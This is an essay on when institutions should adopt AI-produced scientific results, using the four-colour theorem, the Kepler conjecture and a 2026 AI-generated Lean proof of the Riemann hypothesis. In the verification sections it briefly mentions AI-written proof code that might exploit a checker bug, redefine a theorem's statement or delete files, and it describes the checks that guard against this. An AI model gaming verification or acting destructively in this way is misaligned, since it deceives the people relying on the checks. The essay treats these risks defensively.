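# When society should adopt scientific conclusions reached by AI in frameworks humans did not author

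## What it means to accept a conclusion from a machine

Researchers have used electronic computers to reach scientific conclusions since the 1940s, and for decades people wrote the rules that the machines followed. BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s, searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in research, that human scientists had spelled out all the logic such systems used. Today's AI systems instead get most of their behaviour from training on data. They produce proofs, protein structures, weather forecasts and candidate materials, and often no person devised the steps from the question to the answer.

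Suppose that a result of this sort passes every available test, but nobody can say why it is true. Mathematicians were in roughly this position in November 2026. Software had confirmed an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the form of the proof basically incomprehensible. Should a journal publish such a result, a regulator license a drug based on it, or an engineer rely on it in a design? The answers may differ even where the evidence is the same, because each decision involves a different commitment; a journal editor, for example, can print a correction if the result turns out to be wrong.

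### Belief, acceptance and adoption

Believing a claim is different from relying on it. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen defined the difference in 1992, and Dellsén quotes his definitions in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. People can choose to adopt such a policy, whereas they mostly cannot choose what they believe.

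*Cognitive attitudes and values in science* (McKaughan and Elliott, 2015) gives an example, from the philosopher Keith Frankish, of believing something without relying on it. A man believes that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded. Someone offers him a small sum to aim it at a person he loves and pull the trigger. He can reasonably decline to rely on his belief without holding it any less firmly.

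A person can also accept a theory without believing it. Dellsén imagines a physicist who cannot bring herself to believe that matter consists of atoms, but who uses atomic theory whenever she explains Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid. She accepts the theory in the sense that matters for research, because she uses it as a premise in further work whether or not she is certain of it. Assuming a claim for an afternoon to see what follows from it is a weaker commitment and does not count as acceptance.

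Adoption is an institution's commitment to act on a claim. A medicines agency that licenses a drug has adopted the claim that the drug is safe enough to sell, and the licence has the same effect whatever its officials privately feel. It also reaches patients who never saw the evidence. (The word has other uses. The philosopher Hugh Lacey, whose scheme McKaughan and Elliott summarise, says that scientists "adopt" a claim when they prefer it to its rivals as a guide to ongoing research, and he keeps "endorse" for claims that are well enough supported to inform action.)

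Treating acceptance as belief with a high enough level of confidence causes problems when claims are combined. Suppose a researcher relies on a claim only if she is more than 90 per cent confident of it. Two independent claims at 94 per cent each meet this threshold. The claim that both are true, at about 88 per cent, does not, though anyone who uses the two together as premises is already relying on it. With 22 independent claims at 90 per cent each, the chance that at least one is false is above 90 per cent. Dellsén responds that the demands to be consistent and to stand by what follows apply to what people accept when they are trying to explain something, not to what they believe. In a field that builds on hundreds of machine results, small doubts about each result can add up to serious doubt that all of them are true.

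### What adoption depends on

On the classic view, how much evidence a conclusion needs depends on the stakes. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would ask for a high degree of confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and for much less that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. Ordinary statistical tests involve the same decision. A scientist who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of one kind of error, and no theory dictates that figure.

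The philosopher Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to decide whether to accept it. Rudner had already anticipated this reply, arguing that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability, which also requires a value judgment. Philosophers still disagree. *Acceptance, Values, and Inductive Risk* (2013), for instance, argues that Cohen's notion of acceptance is enough to let the consequences of error influence standards of evidence within research. This dispute matters less for adoption than it might seem to, since Jeffrey's position also leaves whoever has to act to weigh the consequences of error.

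Rudner's argument concerns how strong the evidence must be before a conclusion is accepted. It does not cover what an institution should do while the evidence falls short, or whether it can reverse its decision later. Health economists have had to address these questions because health services must often decide on new treatments when little is known about them. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out four possible decisions: approve, approve while research continues, allow the treatment only within a research study, or reject.

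The choice among them depends heavily on reversibility. If a hospital system buys equipment with a long working life and the guidance changes halfway through, it cannot recover the money spent on the unused years. So a treatment that looks worth its price on present evidence may still belong in a research study for now, as Claxton and colleagues show. Approval can also make a randomised trial impossible, because once a treatment is in general use, doctors have ethical objections to withholding it and few patients volunteer.

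Waiting also harms the patients who would have benefited in the meantime. *Evidence-based decision making*, another paper on health care payers, says that restricting a technology to research makes sense if the value of keeping one's options open makes up for the losses from delay. This reasoning was not designed for AI, but it applies regardless of who or what produced the evidence. A weather service that runs a new model alongside its old one can drop the new one next month, while an engineer who has poured the concrete cannot easily undo the decision, even if both had equally good grounds.

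### How an idea is found and how it is justified

Some people's first objection to a machine's conclusion is that a machine came up with it. Philosophy of science has a standard tool for such objections, the distinction Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) between the context of discovery and the context of justification. He observed that real thinking is vague and fluctuating, and often skips steps that a complete argument would need. He proposed that the theory of knowledge should build a "rational reconstruction", an orderly series of steps that would justify the move from the starting point to the conclusion, instead of describing the actual thinking. He illustrated this with the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem, which belongs to the context of discovery, and how he presents it to the public, which belongs to the context of justification.

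The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that he had pictured the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring, which has to be judged by what chemists could show afterwards. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, applies the point to AI and connects it with the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as settling whether it is true. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Mizrahi quotes, suggests that Reichenbach's concerns in 1938 went beyond logic, and that he wanted a theory of knowledge that would rule out any division between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science.

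An odd origin does not by itself discredit a claim. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes a collaboration on knot theory in which neural networks from the AI company DeepMind picked out patterns that suggested conjectures, and mathematicians then proved theorems. Nobody could follow the networks' workings, but the proofs made it unnecessary to do so.

A conclusion's origin can still be a reason to check it more carefully. Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis have appeared every year and almost all were wrong. A reader can open the next one with low expectations without committing a fallacy, as long as she is willing to change her mind if the proof checks out.

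The distinction is harder to apply when a conclusion never gets a separate justification. An AI system may predict the shape of a protein that no laboratory has measured. The main reason to trust the prediction is that the same system did well on other proteins, which is a fact about the prediction's origin. Mizrahi allows that facts about origin can count if scientists assess them as part of the justification. But he thinks systems whose workings nobody can explain fail that assessment, and he would use them only to suggest ideas. Philosophers who think demonstrated reliability is enough reject this restriction.

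### Opacity

The usual name for the problem with such systems is opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the most cited definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

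The definition is relative to a person and a time, so some software is opaque only because its owner keeps the details secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as an example. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, but it would not help with a simulation that runs through too many steps, too fast, for any person or group to go over them, which is the case Humphreys had in mind. He also distinguishes that case from a large collaboration, where no one person understands everything because the members have divided up the work. He uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how humans are to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

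Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and treats opacity as a matter of degree instead, so that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A neural network might, for example, be small enough for a patient student to work through every multiplication by hand. If the multiplications are all the relevant elements, the network is not opaque to her in Humphreys's sense. But she might still have no idea why it labels one picture a cat and another a dog, and on Beisbart's account it would then remain fairly opaque.

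### Three degrees of non-human authorship

Opacity concerns what people can know about a process. Separately, the resulting conclusions vary a good deal in how foreign they are to people.

In a *machine-found argument*, humans posed the question and can state the answer, and the machine supplies only the reasoning in between. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* recounts that in May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Long before the disproof, specialists knew what the conjecture claimed and what it would mean for it to be false.

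A *machine-made prediction* is an answer that a trained model gives in human vocabulary without a derivation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns a three-dimensional shape. A biochemist can read that shape much as she would a measured one, but she cannot trace it back to a principle. Mizrahi contrasts this with rocketry, where engineers who calculate a thrust can point to Newton's second law.

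A *machine-made concept* is a variable, category or principle that a machine has introduced and that has no established human counterpart. Suppose that engineers train a network on films of a swinging mechanism, and it reduces each frame to a few numbers that predict the next frame very well. None of the numbers corresponds to an angle, a speed, an energy or anything else in a physics textbook. They could be quantities that physics had missed, or they could be an accident of the training. Humphreys came close to this case in 2009 when he noted that simulations of many interacting individuals sometimes produce large-scale patterns that nobody could have reached without running them, and that scientists need new descriptions to capture these patterns. In his case, however, people still supply the new description.

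Most of the well-documented cases are machine-found arguments or machine-made predictions. Conclusions about machine-made concepts are therefore partly extrapolation, and deserve less confidence.

### Three kinds of criteria

Proposals for when to rely on results like these are based on independent checking, human understanding, or endorsement by a community, and many combine these criteria.

Independent checking means testing a result by a method that does not share the weaknesses of the system that produced it, such as a laboratory measurement or a separate program that verifies a proof. Doboszewski and Elder would trust opaque machine-learning methods in black hole imaging only where other methods provide independent checks.

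A criterion of human understanding requires that someone grasp why the result holds, beyond knowing that it passed its tests. De Toffoli and Duede defend a version for mathematics, in which a proof should be intelligible and mathematicians should be able to share it.

When a community endorses a result, competent people have examined it and stand behind it. De Toffoli and Duede note that mathematicians have, over centuries, developed social ways of catching one another's errors. According to Mo, people trust human researchers because colleagues can question them and because researchers who mislead others lose their reputation or their place in the field.

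## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians were arguing about whether to trust computers long before AI could prove anything. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using about 1,200 hours of computer time. In 1998 Thomas Hales used large computer calculations to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. People devised both arguments and used computers to work through the cases, which were far too numerous to check by hand. Doubts about each proof took well over a decade to settle.

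### How the four-colour proof works

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point do not count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. A different proof by Peter Guthrie Tait, from 1880, also stood for eleven years before it was found to be wrong. Both were ordinary human proofs that any mathematician could read.

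The later proofs still follow Kempe's general plan. If the theorem were false, some maps would need a fifth colour, and one of those maps would have the fewest countries. The plan is to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains that this requires two things. The first is an *unavoidable set*, a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, at least one of which must occur in every map. (It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner.) The second is *reducibility*. A configuration is reducible if every four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, perhaps after swapping some colours elsewhere.

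The smallest counterexample cannot contain a reducible configuration. If it did, removing the configuration would leave a map with fewer countries, so four colours would be enough for it. That colouring would then extend to the whole map, contradicting the assumption that the whole map needs five. An unavoidable set consisting only of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. A country with three neighbours is reducible, because the neighbours use at most three colours and leave one free. With four neighbours, freeing a colour may require swapping two colours along a chain of countries. Kempe thought that two such swaps would free a colour when there are five neighbours, but Heawood found that the swaps can interfere with each other. Later mathematicians had to replace the single country with five neighbours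 with larger configurations and hope that all of them were reducible.

To show that a set is unavoidable, they use *discharging*, a method that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented. Give every country with *k* borders a charge of 6 − *k*, and write C₅ for the number of countries with five borders, C₇ for the number with seven, and so on. If no country has fewer than five borders, a formula of Euler's implies that the total charge is

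C₅ − C₇ − 2C₈ − 3C₉ − … = 12.

Now suppose a map contains none of the configurations in the set. Fixed rules move charge between neighbouring countries without changing the total of 12. If every country ends up with zero or less, that total is impossible, so no such map exists.

Wilson illustrates this with a set of two configurations that Paul Wernicke found in 1904: a pair of adjacent pentagons, and a pentagon next to a hexagon. In a map with neither of these, every neighbour of a pentagon has at least seven sides. Each pentagon starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of it to each neighbour, which leaves pentagons and hexagons with no charge. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need at least six neighbouring pentagons to become positive. Two of those pentagons would be adjacent, which we have ruled out. Larger countries stay negative for similar reasons.

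Checking reducibility takes much more labour, because someone has to go through every way of colouring the ring of countries around the configuration. The Birkhoff diamond, a group of four pentagons, is surrounded by a ring of six countries, which has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of these extend to the diamond immediately, and the other fifteen do so after swaps. A ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 such colourings. Heesch expected a proof to need about ten thousand configurations. In the 1960s he and Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher who wrote the first program for the job, estimated that checking them all might take 50,000 hours of computer time, far more than they could hope to get.

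Appel and Haken kept changing their discharging rules until every configuration in the resulting set was reducible. They announced the proof in a two-page note, *Every planar map is four colorable* (1976), and published it in full the next year. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) gives the original size of the set as 1,936 configurations, later cut to 1,482, while other histories give the original size as 1,834.

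### Which part people could check

The computer handled reducibility. Appel and Haken established unavoidability by hand, using 487 discharging rules, so a patient reader could in principle check that part. Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, quotes their description of what such a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. Appel and Haken admitted that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail.

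Ulrich Schmidt, a master's student in Aachen, made the most thorough attempt that Thomas knew of. In the year he had for his thesis, he checked about 40 per cent of the unavoidability part and found a significant error. Appel and Haken corrected it in a 1989 book, along with several smaller errors that other people had found. Meanwhile, others had confirmed the reducibility calculations using different programs on different computers.

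The errors that came to light were in the part of the proof that humans could read, though sceptics had expected them in the computer's part. The mathematician Ellen Gethner told Quanta Magazine that people used to ask what would happen if a surge of electricity made the machine miss the one configuration that mattered.

### Tymoczko's objection

A proof is *surveyable* if a competent person can read and check it as a whole. The idea goes back to Wittgenstein, who, as Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explains, did not mean that a proof has to be short or easy. People have to be able to recognise it and reproduce it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko used surveyability to argue that Appel and Haken had done something new and rather troubling. His argument goes roughly like this:

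1. A mathematical proof has to be convincing, surveyable and formalizable (meaning that purely logical steps lead from its assumptions to its conclusion).
2. The Appel–Haken proof is not surveyable. No mathematician has gone through it step by step, as mathematicians do with other proofs, and none could.
3. What fills the gap is the fact that a computer ran a program and gave a certain output. This is the result of an experiment, and it is only as good as the evidence that the machine and the program are reliable.
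4. So anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what "proof" means, and has let experimental evidence into mathematics.

Tymoczko did not claim the theorem was false, and his conclusion leaves mathematicians free to accept it as long as they admit what they are doing. But he thought the admission could cause problems. He imagined a supercomputer producing a proof that the standard axioms for the whole numbers contradict each other, a proof so long that no mathematician could follow more than its outline. He asked whether we would give up arithmetic or decide that the evidence for the computer's reliability was not good enough.

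The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 by attacking the first premise. He argued that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on who is reading. When a student gets lost in a proof, we do not conclude that it isn't a proof, and Teller saw no reason to treat professional mathematicians differently. His argument seems right about the definition of proof, but it is weaker against the second premise, since no amount of training would enable a person to check almost 200,000 colourings of a single ring reliably, again and again. Other critics observed that splitting a problem into cases is an old and respectable method, and that Appel and Haken's proof is only an extreme example.

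The reply that I take most seriously is that plenty of human mathematics fails the same test. 

The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of journal articles. A mathematician who cites it trusts many authors and referees. Such trust is normal, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* notes that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on. But the evidence that those authors and referees were careful is also empirical. If relying on such evidence makes a result partly experimental, mathematics was partly experimental well before 1976.

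A defender of Tymoczko can answer that somebody read each page of the classification, whereas nobody read the colourings. Humphreys makes the same distinction, between a large collaboration and a process too long for any group to follow. The difference is real, but it counts against the computer only if a human reader is the better safeguard, which is doubtful for routine case-checking. Thomas argues that a machine error that recurred identically on every computer, compiler and operating system would be vastly less likely than a human slip in the same amount of work.

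Tymoczko was right that confidence in the four-colour theorem depends partly on evidence about machines, but he was less convincing in treating this as a break with earlier practice. Enayat, following the philosopher Yehuda Rav, makes a separate complaint that a proof can show that a result is true without explaining why. Better evidence about the machines does not address this complaint.

### A second proof and a formal one

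In the 1990s Thomas, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour set out to check the Appel–Haken proof. They soon gave up and decided it would be more useful to find their own. They announced the result in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders et al., 1996), and the full paper followed in 1997. Their proof kept the basic strategy but needed only 633 configurations, and 32 discharging rules instead of 487.

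Appel and Haken had shown unavoidability by hand, but in the new proof Robertson and his colleagues left most of that step to a program as well. They wrote this part out in about 13,000 lines of a formal language, so that a person could check any line and a machine could check them all. Thomas conceded that he and his co-authors lacked the persistence to verify all of it without a computer.

Other people could repeat the work, however. One of Thomas's students verified the reducibility part, and another wrote a new version of the unavoidability part in a different programming language. A student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar then wrote his own programs and confirmed both parts. A full run took several hours on ordinary equipment. The programs used only whole numbers, so there were no rounding errors.

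According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians accepted this proof immediately. If their main objection to the first proof had been that a human could not survey the calculations, they should have liked this one less. It seems more likely that they had wanted an argument short enough to understand in outline, with computations that strangers could repeat. Alternatively, they may have accepted it because they had spent twenty years getting used to computers, and we cannot really separate the two explanations from the history.

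The second proof was also not fully independent of the first, because both depend on the same theory of reducible configurations. A mistake in that theory would have undermined both. But the theory is ordinary mathematics that many people had studied since Kempe, and the new team and its checkers redid the parts of the first proof that nobody could read.

By 1998 mathematicians were also using the theorem as a premise. Thomas describes a result by Louis Kauffman about the vector cross product, an operation whose answer depends on where the brackets are placed. Kauffman showed that for any two ways of bracketing the same product, one can choose the vectors from the three standard unit vectors so that both bracketings give the same nonzero answer. His proof relies on the four-colour theorem, and he also showed that the two statements are equivalent.

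Some doubt remained possible in principle. Thomas pointed out that his team had not proved that their compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, was correct, or that the hardware was infallible. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, removed much of this doubt by building a proof of the theorem in Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small part of Coq, the *kernel*, decides whether each step is valid. Anyone who accepts Gonthier's proof still has to trust the kernel and the machine it runs on, but not the separate programs that had checked the configurations. Mathematicians now check AI proofs written in Lean, a newer proof assistant, in much the same way.

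Formal checking has not become a condition of acceptance. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result that leads to a much faster way of colouring maps. They use more than 8,200 configurations and remark that no human needs to look at them. The checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores.

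The team used the programming language C++ for speed. They have no formal proof, because that would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++. Instead they published their code and described each algorithm in enough detail for readers to verify it. They also asked Google's AI model Gemini to review the work, but warned that this guarantees nothing. All the correct proofs so far use computers, and Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like one that does not.

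### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1831 that this is true if the spheres form a regular lattice. Irregular arrangements are harder to rule out because some are denser than Kepler's over a small region. László Fejes Tóth showed in 1953 that a finite, though enormous, number of calculations would settle the question.

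Hales found a way to carry this out by reducing the problem to finding the minimum of a function with 150 variables. In 1992 he and his student Samuel Ferguson began working through more than 5,000 configurations of spheres. For each one they had to show that the function always stayed above its value for Kepler's packing. They used linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, and had to solve about 100,000 linear programming problems. In August 1998 Hales announced that the proof was complete. It consisted of 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of programs, data and results.

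Mathematicians had reasons to be careful with it. Wu-Yi Hsiang announced a proof of the conjecture in 1990 and received much praise, but the consensus now is that his proof is incomplete. In 1993, researchers overturned a related belief of Lord Kelvin's about the most efficient foam, which had seemed correct for a century.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, agreed to publish Hales's proof if a panel of twelve referees accepted it. The referees worked on it for four years. In 2003 the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were "99% certain" that the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. In 2005 the journal still published a long article by Hales with the part of the proof that did not involve computers, and papers on the computations began to appear the following year.

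The 99 per cent figure was an uncalculated estimate of how confident the referees felt after they ran out of ways to check the proof. The editors had to decide whether that confidence was enough, and for a single theorem it probably was. It would be weaker than it sounds as a general standard, because small doubts add up once mathematicians build on many such theorems.

Hales was not satisfied either, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the conjecture. In 2007 he estimated that it would take about 20 years of work, and in 2012 he published a detailed plan. The team announced on 10 August 2014 that they had finished the proof, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Hales and 21 co-authors released a paper on it in January 2015, and the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* accepted it in 2017. In *What mathematicians should know about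 the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the total at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

### What changed minds, and how long it took

| Step | Four-colour theorem | Kepler conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer-assisted proof announced | 1976 | 1998 |
| Main journal publication | 1977 (after 1 year) | 2005 (after 7 years) |
| Simpler second proof | 1996–97 (after about 20 years) | none before the formal proof |
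| Formal proof finished | 2005 (after 29 years) | 2014 (after 16 years) |

The four-colour theorem won acceptance mainly through its second proof. The simplification mattered mainly because it made the proof practical to repeat. A student could rewrite a 633-configuration proof, whereas Schmidt had spent his year on less than half of one part of the original. By the time Gonthier finished, eight years later, few people still needed convincing.

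No second team supplied a different proof of the Kepler conjecture, so formal checking was more important. Most mathematicians already treated the conjecture as a theorem because of the referees' report, but more refereeing was unlikely to remove the last doubt, since the panel had spent four years on the proof. Flyspeck replaced the referees' partial check of the calculations with a complete one.

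The long delays were mostly due to the amount of labour required, which is now much smaller. Hales reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which AI had generated in 11 days.

Every concept in these two proofs came from people. Kempe's colour swaps date from 1879, Heesch invented discharging, and linear programming was a standard tool before Hales used it. Humans also posed the questions and defined the cases that the computers went through. This made checking easier, because a sceptic who distrusted someone else's program could look up what "reducible" means and write her own.

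## The Riemann hypothesis, proved by AI in 2026

An AI system produced much of the reasoning in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026, which was not true of the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Mathematicians certified the result the day after it appeared, before anyone had written a full explanation of why the proof works.

### What the hypothesis says

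Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, but they do so irregularly. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula that ignores the irregularities predicts about 130 more. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count. Maier describes this as the best possible control over the count of primes.

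The hypothesis itself does not mention primes. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is an infinite sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one factor for each prime gives the same value:

ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that the zeta function's sum over whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying all the factors produces each term of the sum exactly once. Facts about the zeta function are therefore indirectly facts about primes.

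Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and according to the hypothesis they all lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and zeros further to the right add bigger ripples. A zero with real part 0.9 would sometimes make the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x* almost as large as *x*⁰·⁹, far more than the square root of *x*.

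### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the same statement for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. The second result is the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis in the sense Alpöge used.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17.5 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. The code is roughly seven times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Alpöge did have a written version, whose first theorem began by observing that a number other than one half is either larger or smaller than one half. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he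 thought posting it would be inappropriate.

Riemann posed the question and the answer is easy to state, so this is mostly a machine-found argument. Alpöge contributed too, working with Claude for months and choosing the general approach. But he credits Claude with many of the later ideas and says that he has not mastered some of the mathematics they depend on. The mathematician Terence Tao listed this result and two other AI-assisted results that came out the same day in order of how well people had "digested" them, and he put this one last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

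### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a guide to interpreting such claims on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He was responding to a large release of AI mathematics by OpenAI the month before. In his view, Lean code from an AI can be strong evidence for a theorem, but only after somebody has answered four questions:

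1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities from 21 November, answers the same four questions favourably. It expresses full confidence that the proof is correct.

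Buzzard had done something similar in September, when he compiled and checked Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. That proof followed papers that number theorists already knew, and in Xena's *FLT* (2026) Buzzard says he had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof for the code to follow, so nearly all the evidence had to come from the checks.

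Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can go wrong. Here is a natural attempt, which Lean compiles without complaint:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

Lean counts zero as a natural number. Taking *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles because a statement only has to be well formed, not true. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive fixes it.

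This slip would be noticed, since any attempt to prove the false statement would fail. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. For example, adding a condition that no numbers can meet would make the "theorem" trivially true, and its proof would compile.

A mathematician who knows Lean can read two lines and spot the zero. Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard mentions the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its code proves it.

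The Riemann hypothesis was a far easier case, because Mathlib already contained a one-line statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In words, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. This time it matters that 0 is a natural number, because *n* = 0 gives the zero at −2. The statement excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return one for every input.

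Code that nobody has compiled may contain steps that do not work. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and told Anthropic that he could not vouch for it until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files. Dozens of people had reported that they compiled the Riemann proof successfully by the day after its release.

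His third question is needed because a program can use a familiar name for something else. Lean allows code to introduce its own notation and commands, so a file that ends with a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" might have changed a definition the theorem uses. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proofs. Two tools then compared these statements with what Alpöge's code proves.

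As a further check, Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a theorem depends on. Lean lets authors leave a placeholder where a proof is missing, but any theorem that depends on a placeholder has an extra entry on its list. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so none of them relies on a missing proof.

The question of validity comes down to Lean's kernel. Checkers worked from an export of the proof, a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the results as they arrived in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, his table stood roughly like this:

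| Question | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it compile? | Build all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Compare Mathlib's files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| | List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| | Match five theorems to Mathlib's definitions, using con-leche | All five match |
| | Match them using a second tool, Comparator | Statements match; full run unfinished |
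| Is it valid? | Lean's kernel, module by module | Accepts all 175,187 |
| | nanoda, a separate checker | Accepts, in 28 minutes |
| | con-leche, a verified checker | Accepts, in just over 3 minutes |
| | lean4lean, another checker | Accepts all, five of them after a rerun |
| | Lean's kernel on the exported file | Still running |

The five reruns were needed because lean4lean had hit its default step limit. Older versions of con-leche could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland used a newer version. The joint statement the next day reported that Lean's official kernel had also accepted the exported file. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that his own checks, run from Alpöge's original archive, also finished without errors.

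### The kernel bug of July 2026

Sutherland used so many checkers partly because Lean's kernel had recently accepted a false proof. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

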